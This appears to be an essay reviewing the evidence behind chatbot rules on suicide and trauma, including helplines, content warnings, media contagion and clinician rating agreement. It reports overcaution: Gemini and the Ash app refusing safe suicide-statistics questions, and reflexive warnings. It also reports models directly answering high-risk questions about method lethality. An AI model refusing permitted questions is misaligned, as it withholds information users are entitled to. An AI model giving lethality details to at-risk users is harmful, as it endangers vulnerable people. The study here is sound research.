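In the 1980s and 1990s, many people who had just been through a disaster, an assault or a crash were offered psychological debriefing. This was usually a single session within hours or days of the event, in which they described what had happened, heard that their reactions were normal and learned what to expect. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* explains that debriefing was meant to prevent lasting symptoms by helping people process their emotions quickly. Anyone exposed to the event qualified, with or without symptoms.

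Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, first reviewed debriefing in 1997 and found no benefit. Most treatment guidelines now advise against routine single sessions. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises the 2003 version of the review, by Rose and colleagues, which covered 11 trials among survivors of road accidents, violence, miscarriage and other events. Six trials found no clear effect and two found harm. The trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm.

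Clinicians could easily have missed this, because most people recover from a trauma without treatment, and recovery after a debriefing looks like a result of it. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, excluded studies without a usable comparison group because they showed such large apparent benefits, which natural recovery could explain. Among the controlled studies, four found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, and the overall results did not consistently support debriefing.

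According to *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, debriefing may cause harm because going over the event repeatedly interferes with a recovery that was already under way. This is a hypothesis, and the harm itself is less certain than the lack of benefit, since only two of the 11 trials found harm. Debriefing may also work differently for a team of firefighters who know one another than for a lone accident victim, which could explain why results from the workplace studies look slightly better.

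If a user writes an hour after a car crash, a model should not lead them through the event step by step or tell them that talking now will prevent PTSD. It can ask whether they are safe and whether anyone is with them, and listen if they want to describe what happened. The trials tested a structured session given to everyone, so they are no reason to change the subject when somebody wants to talk. They are also no reason to avoid asking directly about suicide, because a question about present intentions takes a few seconds and does not require the user to relive the crash.

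### Content warnings reduce distress

A content warning tells people that potentially distressing material is coming. Some people reserve "trigger warning" for warnings aimed at people with trauma or PTSD, but *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* notes that what triggers their symptoms is unpredictable and varies greatly from person to person. Supporters of warnings argue that people who know what is coming can prepare for it and so feel less upset.

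Experiments have mostly shown no such effect. In six experiments by Sanson and colleagues, participants read a passage or watched a film clip, with or without a warning beforehand. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* reports that the two groups responded similarly. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* sums up the result as "neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful".

Victoria Bridgland and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a meta-analysis published in 2023. Warnings did not change how upset people were by the material or how well they understood it, but they reliably made people feel worse while they waited for it. Students seem to expect this. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 60% agreed that a warning would increase their negative feelings in advance, and 73% thought it would do so for others.

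The experiments are less informative about people with PTSD, who are the main reason for having warnings. Kimble and colleagues gave 123 undergraduates a passage about physical and sexual assault, after a warning worded positively, negatively or neutrally. Those who met provisional criteria for PTSD were more distressed at every point over the next two weeks, whichever warning they had seen. But every participant received a warning, so the study cannot show whether a warning is better than none.

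Most of these experiments also measured how people felt after seeing the material, but a warning may be most useful to someone who then decides not to look. In the survey of beliefs, 48% of students expected a warning to make them avoid the material, while 22% expected it to make them want to see it. Bridgland and colleagues found little evidence that warnings make people avoid it.

There is therefore no good reason for a model to begin every reply about a sensitive subject with "This may be upsetting". A user who asked about grief already knows the subject, and the experiments suggest that the warning does little except cause brief dread. A warning makes more sense when the user could not have guessed what was coming, such as a rape in a summary of a novel. It is then justified because it lets the user choose whether to read on, and a developer who writes such a rule should not claim that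 it prevents distress.

Content warnings are also an imperfect example of a clinical belief, because the surveys and experiments above concern students and classrooms and don't show how many clinicians ever believed that warnings reduce distress.

### Public accounts of suicide cause imitation

Suicide prevention groups have long asked journalists to leave out the method, avoid dramatic headlines and not present suicide as a solution to problems. They fear that coverage will lead to imitative suicides, known as the Werther effect after a Goethe novel whose hero kills himself and whose readers were said to have copied him. In this case, the practitioners' caution has largely proved right.

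*Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* summarises a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared suicide rates before and after news coverage of real suicides, using data from 1947 to 2016. Suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The evidence is strongest for coverage of celebrity suicides.

Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found in daily South Korean data from 2005 to 2018 that suicides increased by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. Women and younger people reacted more strongly, and people were more likely to imitate the suicide of a celebrity of their own sex and to use the same method.

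Researchers can't randomly assign people across a country to read about a suicide, so these studies compare suicides in different periods. They don't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Coincidence is still unlikely, because a general rise in despair would not start within a day, involve mostly one method and mainly affect people who resembled the celebrity. The effect of the coverage is harder to separate from the effect of the news itself, since some fans might have died however carefully newspapers reported it. The studies are therefore better evidence that a celebrity's death is dangerous than that any particular guideline reduces the danger.

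Coverage can also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character who is talked out of killing himself in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* reviews research on both kinds of influence. One example is the American rapper Logic's song "1-800-273-8255", named after what was then the US suicide lifeline's number. The song's narrator calls the lifeline and recovers. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reported in 2021 that in the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the lifeline received about 9,900 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9%. There were also about 245 fewer suicides than expected, or 5.5%, although that estimate is imprecise. A blanket rule against discussing suicide would exclude stories like this one.

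Leaving out suicide methods is the rule with the best support for a model, and it should apply to news summaries and fiction as well as to direct questions. The model can also avoid describing suicide as a relief or a solution, and can mention people who came through a crisis. It is unknown how much this would help, because a chatbot writes for one person who asked, whereas a newspaper prints one story for millions of readers, most of whom did not ask for it.

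A chatbot could be more dangerous than a newspaper in one respect, because it can tailor a story to its reader. If people are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them, a suicidal user could be at greater risk after reading a story in which a character with the user's age, job and troubles dies. No study seems to have tested this, but the risk is plausible enough to justify a rule against writing such stories.

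### Giving a helpline number helps

The rule that a model should give a helpline number is one of the most widespread. There is more evidence about the conversation with the helpline than about any other step between seeing the number and being helped by it. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 101 adolescents with suicidal intent who had telephone counselling. By the end of the session, their mental state had improved and their suicidal feelings were less urgent. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues studied a larger group, 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis centres, in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007). Suicidality fell during the call, and among the 380 callers the researchers reached again, hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the following weeks.

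Neither study had a comparison group, so some callers might have felt better an hour later without the call. Callers who were doing well may also have been more likely to agree to a second interview. A randomized control group is hard to arrange because no crisis line could ethically leave half of its suicidal callers unanswered.

Effects on deaths are harder still to study. In July 2022, 988 replaced the ten-digit number in Logic's song, but its effect on national suicide figures can't be separated from those of the economy, drug use and much else that changed in the same period. The song's effect is easier to study because the song made the number famous within weeks, but listeners also heard a story of recovery, which may have helped them more than the number did.

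Some trials in hospitals and clinics are relevant to the question but don't answer it. In the soldiers' trial, everyone received a card with crisis numbers, including the contract group, in which five of 32 attempted suicide. The card alone clearly didn't protect everyone, but because every group received it, there is no way to tell how many attempts it prevented. Dazzi and colleagues also cite a French trial with 605 participants, in which people whom the researchers phoned a month after a suicide attempt were less likely to try again over the following year. A number on a screen, by contrast, requires the person to make the call, and they may be exhausted, ashamed or frightened.

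The closest thing to a test of referral by a chatbot is a 2019 study by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock on the app run by Koko, whose planning tool Anthropic now recommends. A classifier identified users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app offered all of them crisis services. A random half also went through a short automated exchange about what might stop them from making contact. Only 21.8% of users in crisis said they were "very likely" to use the services. The most common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, the exchange raised reported use of crisis services by 23%.

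That result is encouraging, but only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and the trial measured whether they reported using a service, not whether they were safer. Both groups saw the referral, so the trial compared a better way of giving it with a plainer one. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of a general chatbot to see or not see a helpline number and then measured how they fared.

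Anthropic's help page says studies "consistently show" that crisis counselling reduces distress, but it cites none. Taken literally, the claim fairly describes what callers report by the end of a call. But "consistently" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because studies without comparison groups can agree with one another and all share the same error. A worried reader could also take the claim to mean that helplines prevent suicides, which these studies don't establish. "Many callers feel less distressed by the end of the call" would be safer wording.

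None of this is a reason to remove the number. By the earlier arithmetic, a very small benefit justifies a banner if the annoyance is small, and Anthropic keeps it small by letting users dismiss the banner and not showing it again for about two hours. A rule is weak if it treats the number as the whole reply. Following the Koko trial's example, a model could give the number, say what happens when someone calls, ask what might make calling difficult, and continue the conversation. A developer could also run its own trial without withholding help from anyone, by showing every user the number in one of two forms and comparing how many people in each group contact the service.

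### The score

| Belief | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about suicide plants the idea | Failed | Rare harms, and repeated questions from a chatbot |
| A promise protects | No good evidence, and a plan did better in one small trial | Whether promises do harm |
| Immediate debriefing prevents illness | Failed, with some signs of harm | Whether it helps teams at work |
| Content warnings reduce distress | Failed | People with PTSD |
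| Public accounts cause imitation | Largely held | Whether this applies to private chats |
| A helpline number helps | Callers feel better, but the effect of showing the number is unknown | Whether it prevents attempts or deaths |

Only one of the six beliefs held up well, but the six are not a representative sample of what clinicians believe. Researchers tend to run trials on beliefs that somebody already doubts, and the surprising results become famous. Many correct beliefs, such as that mocking a suicidal patient makes him worse, have never been tested in a trial, so this count leaves them out.

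Clinicians also never all held these beliefs. Even in the surveys that Dazzi and colleagues cite as evidence of the problem, most doctors did not say that asking about suicide was dangerous, and 43% of the Minnesota psychiatrists who responded did not use contracts. Many of the people who ran the trials were clinicians. Measuring how often clinicians are wrong would require testing a random sample from a list of everything they believe about such conversations, and no such list exists.

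The failed beliefs all concern outcomes that clinicians learn about late or never, such as whether a patient develops PTSD a year later or would have attempted suicide without promising not to. Kahneman and Klein would expect professional intuition to be poor in such cases. Six beliefs chosen for their relevance to chatbots cannot confirm that theory, but they give a developer reason to look for a trial before turning a clinician's prediction about later harm into a rule, and to label the rule as untested if there isn't one.

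## How far clinicians agree on what a model should say

A developer who trains a model on one clinician's ratings assumes that another clinician would have given roughly the same ones. In studies published since 2025, agreement between clinicians has ranged from almost none to fairly good. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in what the clinicians had to judge.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

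Jafari and colleagues report the lowest agreement figures. They wrote prompts about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scoring guide and practising on examples. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on the eight factors described earlier, without knowing which model had written it.

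The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Across the eight factors, the correlation ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply made the limits of an AI clear ("boundaries"), to 0.295, for active listening.

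The three psychiatrists agreed less on dangerous subjects. Their scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the mean of the three by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but in their figures disagreement was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations.

An average distance of about half a point on a five-point scale may be fairly small. The intraclass correlation is low partly because most replies were decent, which left little real variation to detect. The psychiatrists' overall averages ran from 3.64 to 4.19. The study therefore shows that three psychiatrists could not reliably rank mostly acceptable replies, though they might still have agreed about a reply that encouraged suicide.

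Some of the disagreement was systematic, with psychiatrist A scoring higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists' ratings differed because they had different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat for good. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context. Because a model can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the model said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without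 claiming to be therapy.

Of the three raters, C gave the highest average scores on the two harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78. In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content. By that guide, C found the replies the least dangerous, while still thinking them poor on empathy and boundaries. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that C saw the replies as both more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did.

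They also reported Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203, which they take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. If two raters gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no raters ranked two replies in opposite orders.

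The study had only three raters, each with a different outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from the effect of the person who holds it. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each scored each reply only once, so their consistency is unknown, and some of what looks like disagreement on principle may be inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and ask for replications with other panels. Disagreement would not be unusual in psychiatry. They cite field trials in which clinicians diagnosed the same patients, and chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

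### What a percentage of agreement is worth

OpenAI gives a more reassuring number. Clinicians judged whether its models' replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable or undesirable, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. But two raters who guessed would also agree fairly often, and how often depends on the share of replies they call bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

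kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters call a share *b* of the replies bad, chance agreement is *b*² + (1 − *b*)². When each calls half the replies bad, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.24 ÷ 0.50, or 0.48. When each calls a fifth bad, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.19.

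| Share of replies called bad | Chance agreement | Kappa if raters agree on 71% | 74% | 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

OpenAI does not report what share its clinicians called undesirable, so its figures are compatible with moderate agreement and with hardly any.

Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low even when raters almost always agree. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, three clinicians marked whether replies met specific criteria. On criteria about disclaimers, such as saying that the model is no substitute for professional care, the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27. Replies met these criteria about 5% of the time, so raters who almost always said "no" would have agreed about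 as often by chance. The clinicians may be good at spotting disclaimers, but a sample with so few of them is weak evidence either way. A developer therefore needs to know the raw agreement and how often replies met the criteria, as well as kappa.

### Why some panels agree more than others

The best agreement comes from a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians judged five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed a possible risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care. They rated each aspect as "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Agreement between the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's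 alpha, was 0.77.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers. Ten clinicians applied 22 safety criteria to 30 conversations, again with three clinicians per conversation, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.55. The table compares these results with the others.

| Study | What clinicians judged | Clinicians | Chance-corrected agreement |
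|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single replies, scored 1 to 5 on eight factors | 3 | 0.15 |
| Mock and colleagues | Whole conversations, on 22 criteria | 10 | 0.55 |
| Rein and colleagues | Last reply in a conversation, on yes-or-no criteria | 3 | 0.64 |
| Rein and colleagues | Safety of each reply, on a three-point scale | The same 3 | 0.03 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations, on a form with 30 items | 6 | 0.77 |

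The first and last rows both report Krippendorff's alpha, so the choice of statistic explains little of the gap between them. The result from Mock and colleagues shows that seeing a whole conversation does not guarantee agreement, though it probably helps somewhat. Psychiatrist B pointed out that someone rating an isolated reply has to imagine who will receive it, and two raters may imagine different people.

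Agreement seems to depend more on what the clinicians have to decide. In the study by Rein and colleagues, the same three clinicians, rating the same conversations, agreed reasonably well on concrete criteria but almost not at all on whether each reply was safe overall. The base-rate problem may again explain part of that drop if they rated nearly every reply safe, but Rein and colleagues do not report the raw agreement. The same pattern also appears within the concrete criteria, where agreement was high on whether a reply gave the right crisis resources (a kappa of 0.77) and much lower on whether it recognised the user's distress (0.33).

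Rein and colleagues looked into the second figure and found that clinicians agreed no more when the user had stated the distress openly, or when the criterion quoted the user's own words. The most likely remaining explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. If a criterion requires a reply to identify a possible suicide attempt, one clinician may want the model to mention the possibility explicitly, while another may accept a reply that only acts on it. A clearer instruction could resolve this, but somebody would first have to decide which reading is right.

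*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar spread in agreement between two experts, with a kappa of 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. Clinicians can agree almost unanimously on whether a user has mentioned suicide while disagreeing about what the model should have said next. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians check 343 conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the clinicians agreed on 97% of them. About 23% of the conversations contained either, so kappa would be roughly 0.9.

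Raters' training and background probably affect agreement too. Bentley and colleagues trained their raters, gave them an item-by-item form and sent them feedback after every 30 conversations. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared culture may have inflated agreement. The clinicians in the study by Mock and colleagues came from schools, hospitals and private practice, and they kept disagreeing through two rounds of calibration, mostly over whether a criterion applied at all. No study has varied only the training, so how much it contributes is unknown.

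The two studies also differed in the replies being rated. In the VERA-MH study, 31% of ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm", so the clinicians had large differences in quality to agree about. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had to distinguish between mostly decent replies.

An alpha of 0.77 shows that trained clinicians can apply Spring Health's standard consistently, but not that they would have written the same standard or that another company's clinicians would accept it. A developer who sees only the alpha would also miss some stark disagreements. Of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, 63 set "best practice" against "high potential for harm". This is partly because the worst item on the form determines the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ over one item can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

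### Clinicians' ratings as a yardstick for models

Clinicians' ratings can also show where a model refuses too much or too little. In a study by RAND, an American research organisation, 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide from 1 to 5 for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels by average rating and asked three chatbots each question 100 times. Petrova (2025) reports the results in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

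These models were from late 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies them as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues published results for the same 30 questions on three versions of GPT-5. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

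| Model | Very-low-risk questions | High-risk questions | Very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

The models matched the clinicians at both extremes of risk, except for Gemini's refusals and one question that GPT-5.1 usually answered. Their answers to questions in between varied widely, and newer versions did not become steadily more cautious. GPT-4o mini and Claude often gave direct answers to high-risk questions about how lethal different methods are.

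Gemini had the opposite fault of often refusing to answer questions about suicide statistics, which the clinicians had placed in the safest group. Refusing these questions protects hardly anyone, and a model that won't discuss national suicide figures can't tell a worried user that American suicides are usually lowest in December.

The rerun did not include Gemini or Claude, so it can't show whether Google has fixed the problem. It did include Ash, which most of the researchers help to make. Ash answered 5% of the very-low-risk questions directly, 27% of the low-risk ones, 18% of the medium-risk ones and none of the high-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues say that Ash adjusts its directness to risk more appropriately than the GPT models do. That is true for the high-risk questions, but Ash answered the safest questions directly less often than the medium-risk ones. A company could reasonably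 decide that a therapy app need not answer questions about statistics, but the clinicians' ratings don't support that decision.

The study compared models with the average rating of 13 clinicians, who were a convenience sample, and an average can hide disagreement. A question with an average rating of 3 may be one that every clinician considered moderately risky, or one that half found harmless and half found alarming. In the second case, the clinicians had no common view for a model's answer to match.

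A model can also become less engaged without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the participant checked every reply for five features.

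Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but only 14% invited the user to say more. These invitations became rarer as the user disclosed more. After a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh. Over the same conversations, the replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

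Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and think users could experience it as rejection. They did not measure users' reactions, and they tested one model that few people use for support. Only one participant rated each reply, so the study has no agreement figure of its own. Judd and colleagues did examine another team's data, in which three clinicians had used the same five codes, and found a kappa of 0.82 for whether a reply named a specific source of help and 0.64 for whether it recognised the risk directly. These figures cover only whether a feature is present. Clinicians may still disagree about how much a missing invitation matters, and psychiatrist B would probably mark it down more heavily than psychiatrist A.

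### What training does with a disagreement

The 163 replies that psychiatrist A scored 4 for boundaries and C scored 2 each have an average score of 3. In the scoring guide, a 4 means that the model states its role clearly and recommends professional care where warranted, while a 2 means that it gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 3 means that it gives a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction. A model trained on the averages would therefore learn from a judgement that neither psychiatrist made.

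Averaging clinicians' scores can also steer a model towards a reply that nobody wants. Suppose a user says that everyone would be better off without them. A directive clinician wants the model to urge the user to call a helpline at once, while an exploratory clinician wants it to ask what has happened and keep the user talking. In this invented example, they might score four possible replies as follows.

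| Reply | Directive clinician | Exploratory clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sympathy only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urges the user to call now | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Asks what has happened | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Asks what has happened, then urges the user to call now | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the clinicians rate only the first three replies, a simple reward model could learn that urging a call and asking a question each add 2.5 points. It would then predict a score of 6 for the fourth reply, more than the scale allows, and training would push the chatbot towards that reply. Both clinicians dislike it because it invites the user to talk and then tells them to stop and phone someone else. Real reward models are more flexible and can learn that two features clash, but only if raters have scored some replies that combine them.

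Combining the approaches is sometimes reasonable. The Koko trial described earlier offered users crisis services and also asked what might stop them from contacting those services, which seemed to work. But that combination was deliberate and tested, whereas averaging produces combinations that nobody has examined.

Some disagreements are about facts, and developers should settle those with evidence before counting opinions. For example, the clinicians working with Mock and colleagues found it hard to balance asking about risk against raising worries the teenager didn't have. Developers can check that concern against the trials of asking about suicide, which found no sign that a direct question does harm. Developers have at least four options for the disagreements that remain.

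Averaging is the usual one, and it is good at cancelling random slips. For all the scores in the study by Jafari and colleagues taken together, reliability was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the mean of three. By the standard formula, the mean of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one rater. Reaching 0.75 would take about nine psychiatrists, or about 32 for boundaries alone. Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels can't resolve systematic differences of outlook. More precisely, a larger panel makes the average more stable, so that a second panel of similar clinicians would arrive at nearly the same number. It does not make the number a sensible instruction. Averaging therefore suits qualities such as active listening, if raters want roughly the same thing and differ mainly in how they score it.

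An advantage of majority voting is that the winning label is always one somebody chose. Bentley and colleagues, Rein and colleagues and Mock and colleagues all use it, and it works well for yes-or-no questions such as whether a reply gave a helpline number. But it discards the minority view. In the VERA-MH study, 113 of the 450 judgements were split two to one, and they were recorded in the same way as unanimous ones. If two clinicians see best practice in a reply and the third sees serious danger, the developer may want to hear the third clinician's view.

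Voting on each element separately can also recreate the blended reply. Suppose one clinician wants a helpline number and an open question, another wants the number and a disclaimer, and a third wants the question and the disclaimer. Each element wins by two votes to one, so the rule requires all three, a combination none of the clinicians asked for.

Both methods also make the language models that developers use as graders look better. On the same replies, the panel of models that Rein and colleagues chose had a kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians and 0.82 with the clinicians' majority vote. The second figure is higher because the vote removes each clinician's quirks. For this reason, *What Users Cannot See* warns against concluding that a model outperforms experts just because it agrees with their average more closely than they agree with one another.

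A third option is to keep the spread of ratings. Three scores of 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but only the second set should worry a developer. Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical outlook before they start, and that developers treat wide disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. They also mention methods for training a model to predict how different raters would judge a reply. Keeping the spread preserves the most information, but it costs more, and three ratings give only a rough idea of how opinion varies across the profession. The developer must also still decide how the model should respond, because the user receives only one reply. Choosing more caution isn't neutral when the clinicians disagree about whether caution helps.

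The developer can instead choose one approach and disclose it. OpenAI partly does this with its taxonomies and its clinicians' ideal replies. Disagreements among raters can then show where the taxonomies are unclear. A model trained on one coherent approach should behave more predictably, and disclosure lets outsiders object to the choice. But every user then gets the same approach, including those it doesn't suit, and a company may prefer the one with the least legal risk. High agreement among raters can't justify the choice, since they may just be following the instructions.

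This last option seems best for the user who feels that everyone would be better off without them. A developer might decide that the model should first ask directly about suicide, then urge a call more or less strongly depending on the answer, and publish that order along with the objections of clinicians who disagree. Within such a rule, clinicians can still use the other methods by voting on whether a reply asked the question, averaging their scores for how well it responded to what the user said, and sending any reply that one of them considers dangerous to a second panel.

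## What lived experience can and cannot show

A clinician rating a chatbot's reply has to imagine how a suicidal person would react to it, while someone who has been suicidal may remember how they reacted to one. But people with lived experience do not all want the same thing from a chatbot.

### Who wants what

A Swedish interview study, *Requirements for effective investigation and learning after suicide*, counted five people as having lived experience. Three had been suicidal and two had lost a relative. Microsoft's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI*, a recruitment page for a survey about chatbots, also accepts people who have not been suicidal but are close to someone who has. Pooling these groups can hide a serious disagreement about whether a model should keep a user's secret.

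People who have been suicidal often want what they say kept private. In a comment on Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), a woman who became suicidal after her husband's suicide says that ChatGPT saved her life. She valued being able to admit to being suicidal "and not have someone call the police". Another reader of the site, whose family had called the police, tried Gemini and got only a hotline, which the reader thought existed "to absolve people of guilt".

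Bereaved parents more often want somebody to find out. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn interviewed Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. Reiley wants chatbots to switch to a different mode, perhaps one that brings in outside help, when a user states a clear plan for suicide. She also concedes that many people confide in chatbots because chatbots can't "rat them out". In *Questions for the Record*, Matthew Raine (2025), the father of Adam Raine, tells senators that companies should not be able to conceal evidence of harm to children.

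Carers of someone who is still alive would receive any alert and have to act on it, so their view matters too. The surveys of chatbot users described below don't report carers' answers separately.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on what users want. Its survey covered 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. The screening questions did not cover suicide attempts, so the survey can't show what attempt survivors want.

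Participants ranked six possible replies to a user who is thinking about killing themselves and partly wants to do it. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three referred the user to crisis resources or handed them over to a person. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the referral replies from the average rank of the replies that kept the conversation going. The score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for referral.

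| Participants | Score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

Referral therefore appealed least to the high-risk group, the people most likely to need it. But their score was near zero, which means they had no clear preference on average, not that they opposed referral. The score also combines showing a phone number with connecting the user to a person. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a person first and 24.8% ranked it last. The most popular reply acknowledged what the user had said and then gave standard crisis resources.

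None of the six replies involved telling a relative. Stacey Freedenthal, the social worker who runs Speaking of Suicide and was once suicidal herself, predicts that far fewer people would confide in a chatbot that alerted others. Suppose a share *q* of the people who now confide would stop. Let *A* be the average benefit of an alert to each person who continues, and *S* the benefit of the conversation to each person who stops. Alerts do more good than harm when

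(1 − *q*) × *A* > *q* × *S*

If half would stop confiding in the chatbot, an alert has to do more good than the conversation it prevents. If 80% would stop, it has to do more than four times as much good. Reiley and Freedenthal seem to disagree mainly about *S*, the value of the conversation. Freedenthal thinks that confiding in a well-behaved chatbot is better than confiding in nobody, whereas Reiley thinks that talking to one helped her daughter hide her distress from everyone else. If the same is true of most users, *S* is negative, and they would be better off if the chatbot drove them away.

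### Do listeners discount what patients say?

Some philosophers argue that professionals give too little weight to what patients tell them. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* traces the idea to Miranda Fricker, who used the term epistemic injustice for wrongs that people suffer as holders and sources of knowledge. She distinguished testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker too little because of prejudice, from hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to make sense of an experience because prejudice has left a gap in their society's shared concepts.

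Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied this to health care. *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare* quotes their argument that professionals may see patients as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable" and therefore distrust their accounts. With Paul Crichton, they argued that psychiatric patients are even more exposed. *Is epistemic injustice a worthy application to mental health nurse education?* gives their three reasons: the problems that mental illness itself causes, the higher value placed on professionals' evidence, and entrenched stereotypes.

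*Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences* mentions Kristie Dotson's related idea of "testimonial smothering", in which speakers silence themselves because they expect the listener to mishandle what they say. A patient who tells a therapist "I'm fine" to stay out of hospital may be doing this.

Doubting a patient is not always unjust. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that doctors diagnose using generalisations, many of which are reliable. Fricker's charge of injustice applies only when the doubt comes from prejudice. A developer can check for prejudice by asking whether a clinician who made the same claim on the same grounds would be believed more readily.

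Suppose a user says that a reply felt dismissive, and a psychiatrist says that it was supportive. Siding with the psychiatrist would be hard to defend, because only the user knows how the reply felt. If the user adds that helplines don't save lives, the developer has good reason to doubt the claim, but should be equally sceptical of a psychiatrist who says, without a comparison group, that they do. The nursing paper supports the charge of injustice with patients' accounts of being ignored. These accounts show that many patients feel dismissed, but not how often clinicians dismiss them or whether prejudice is the reason.

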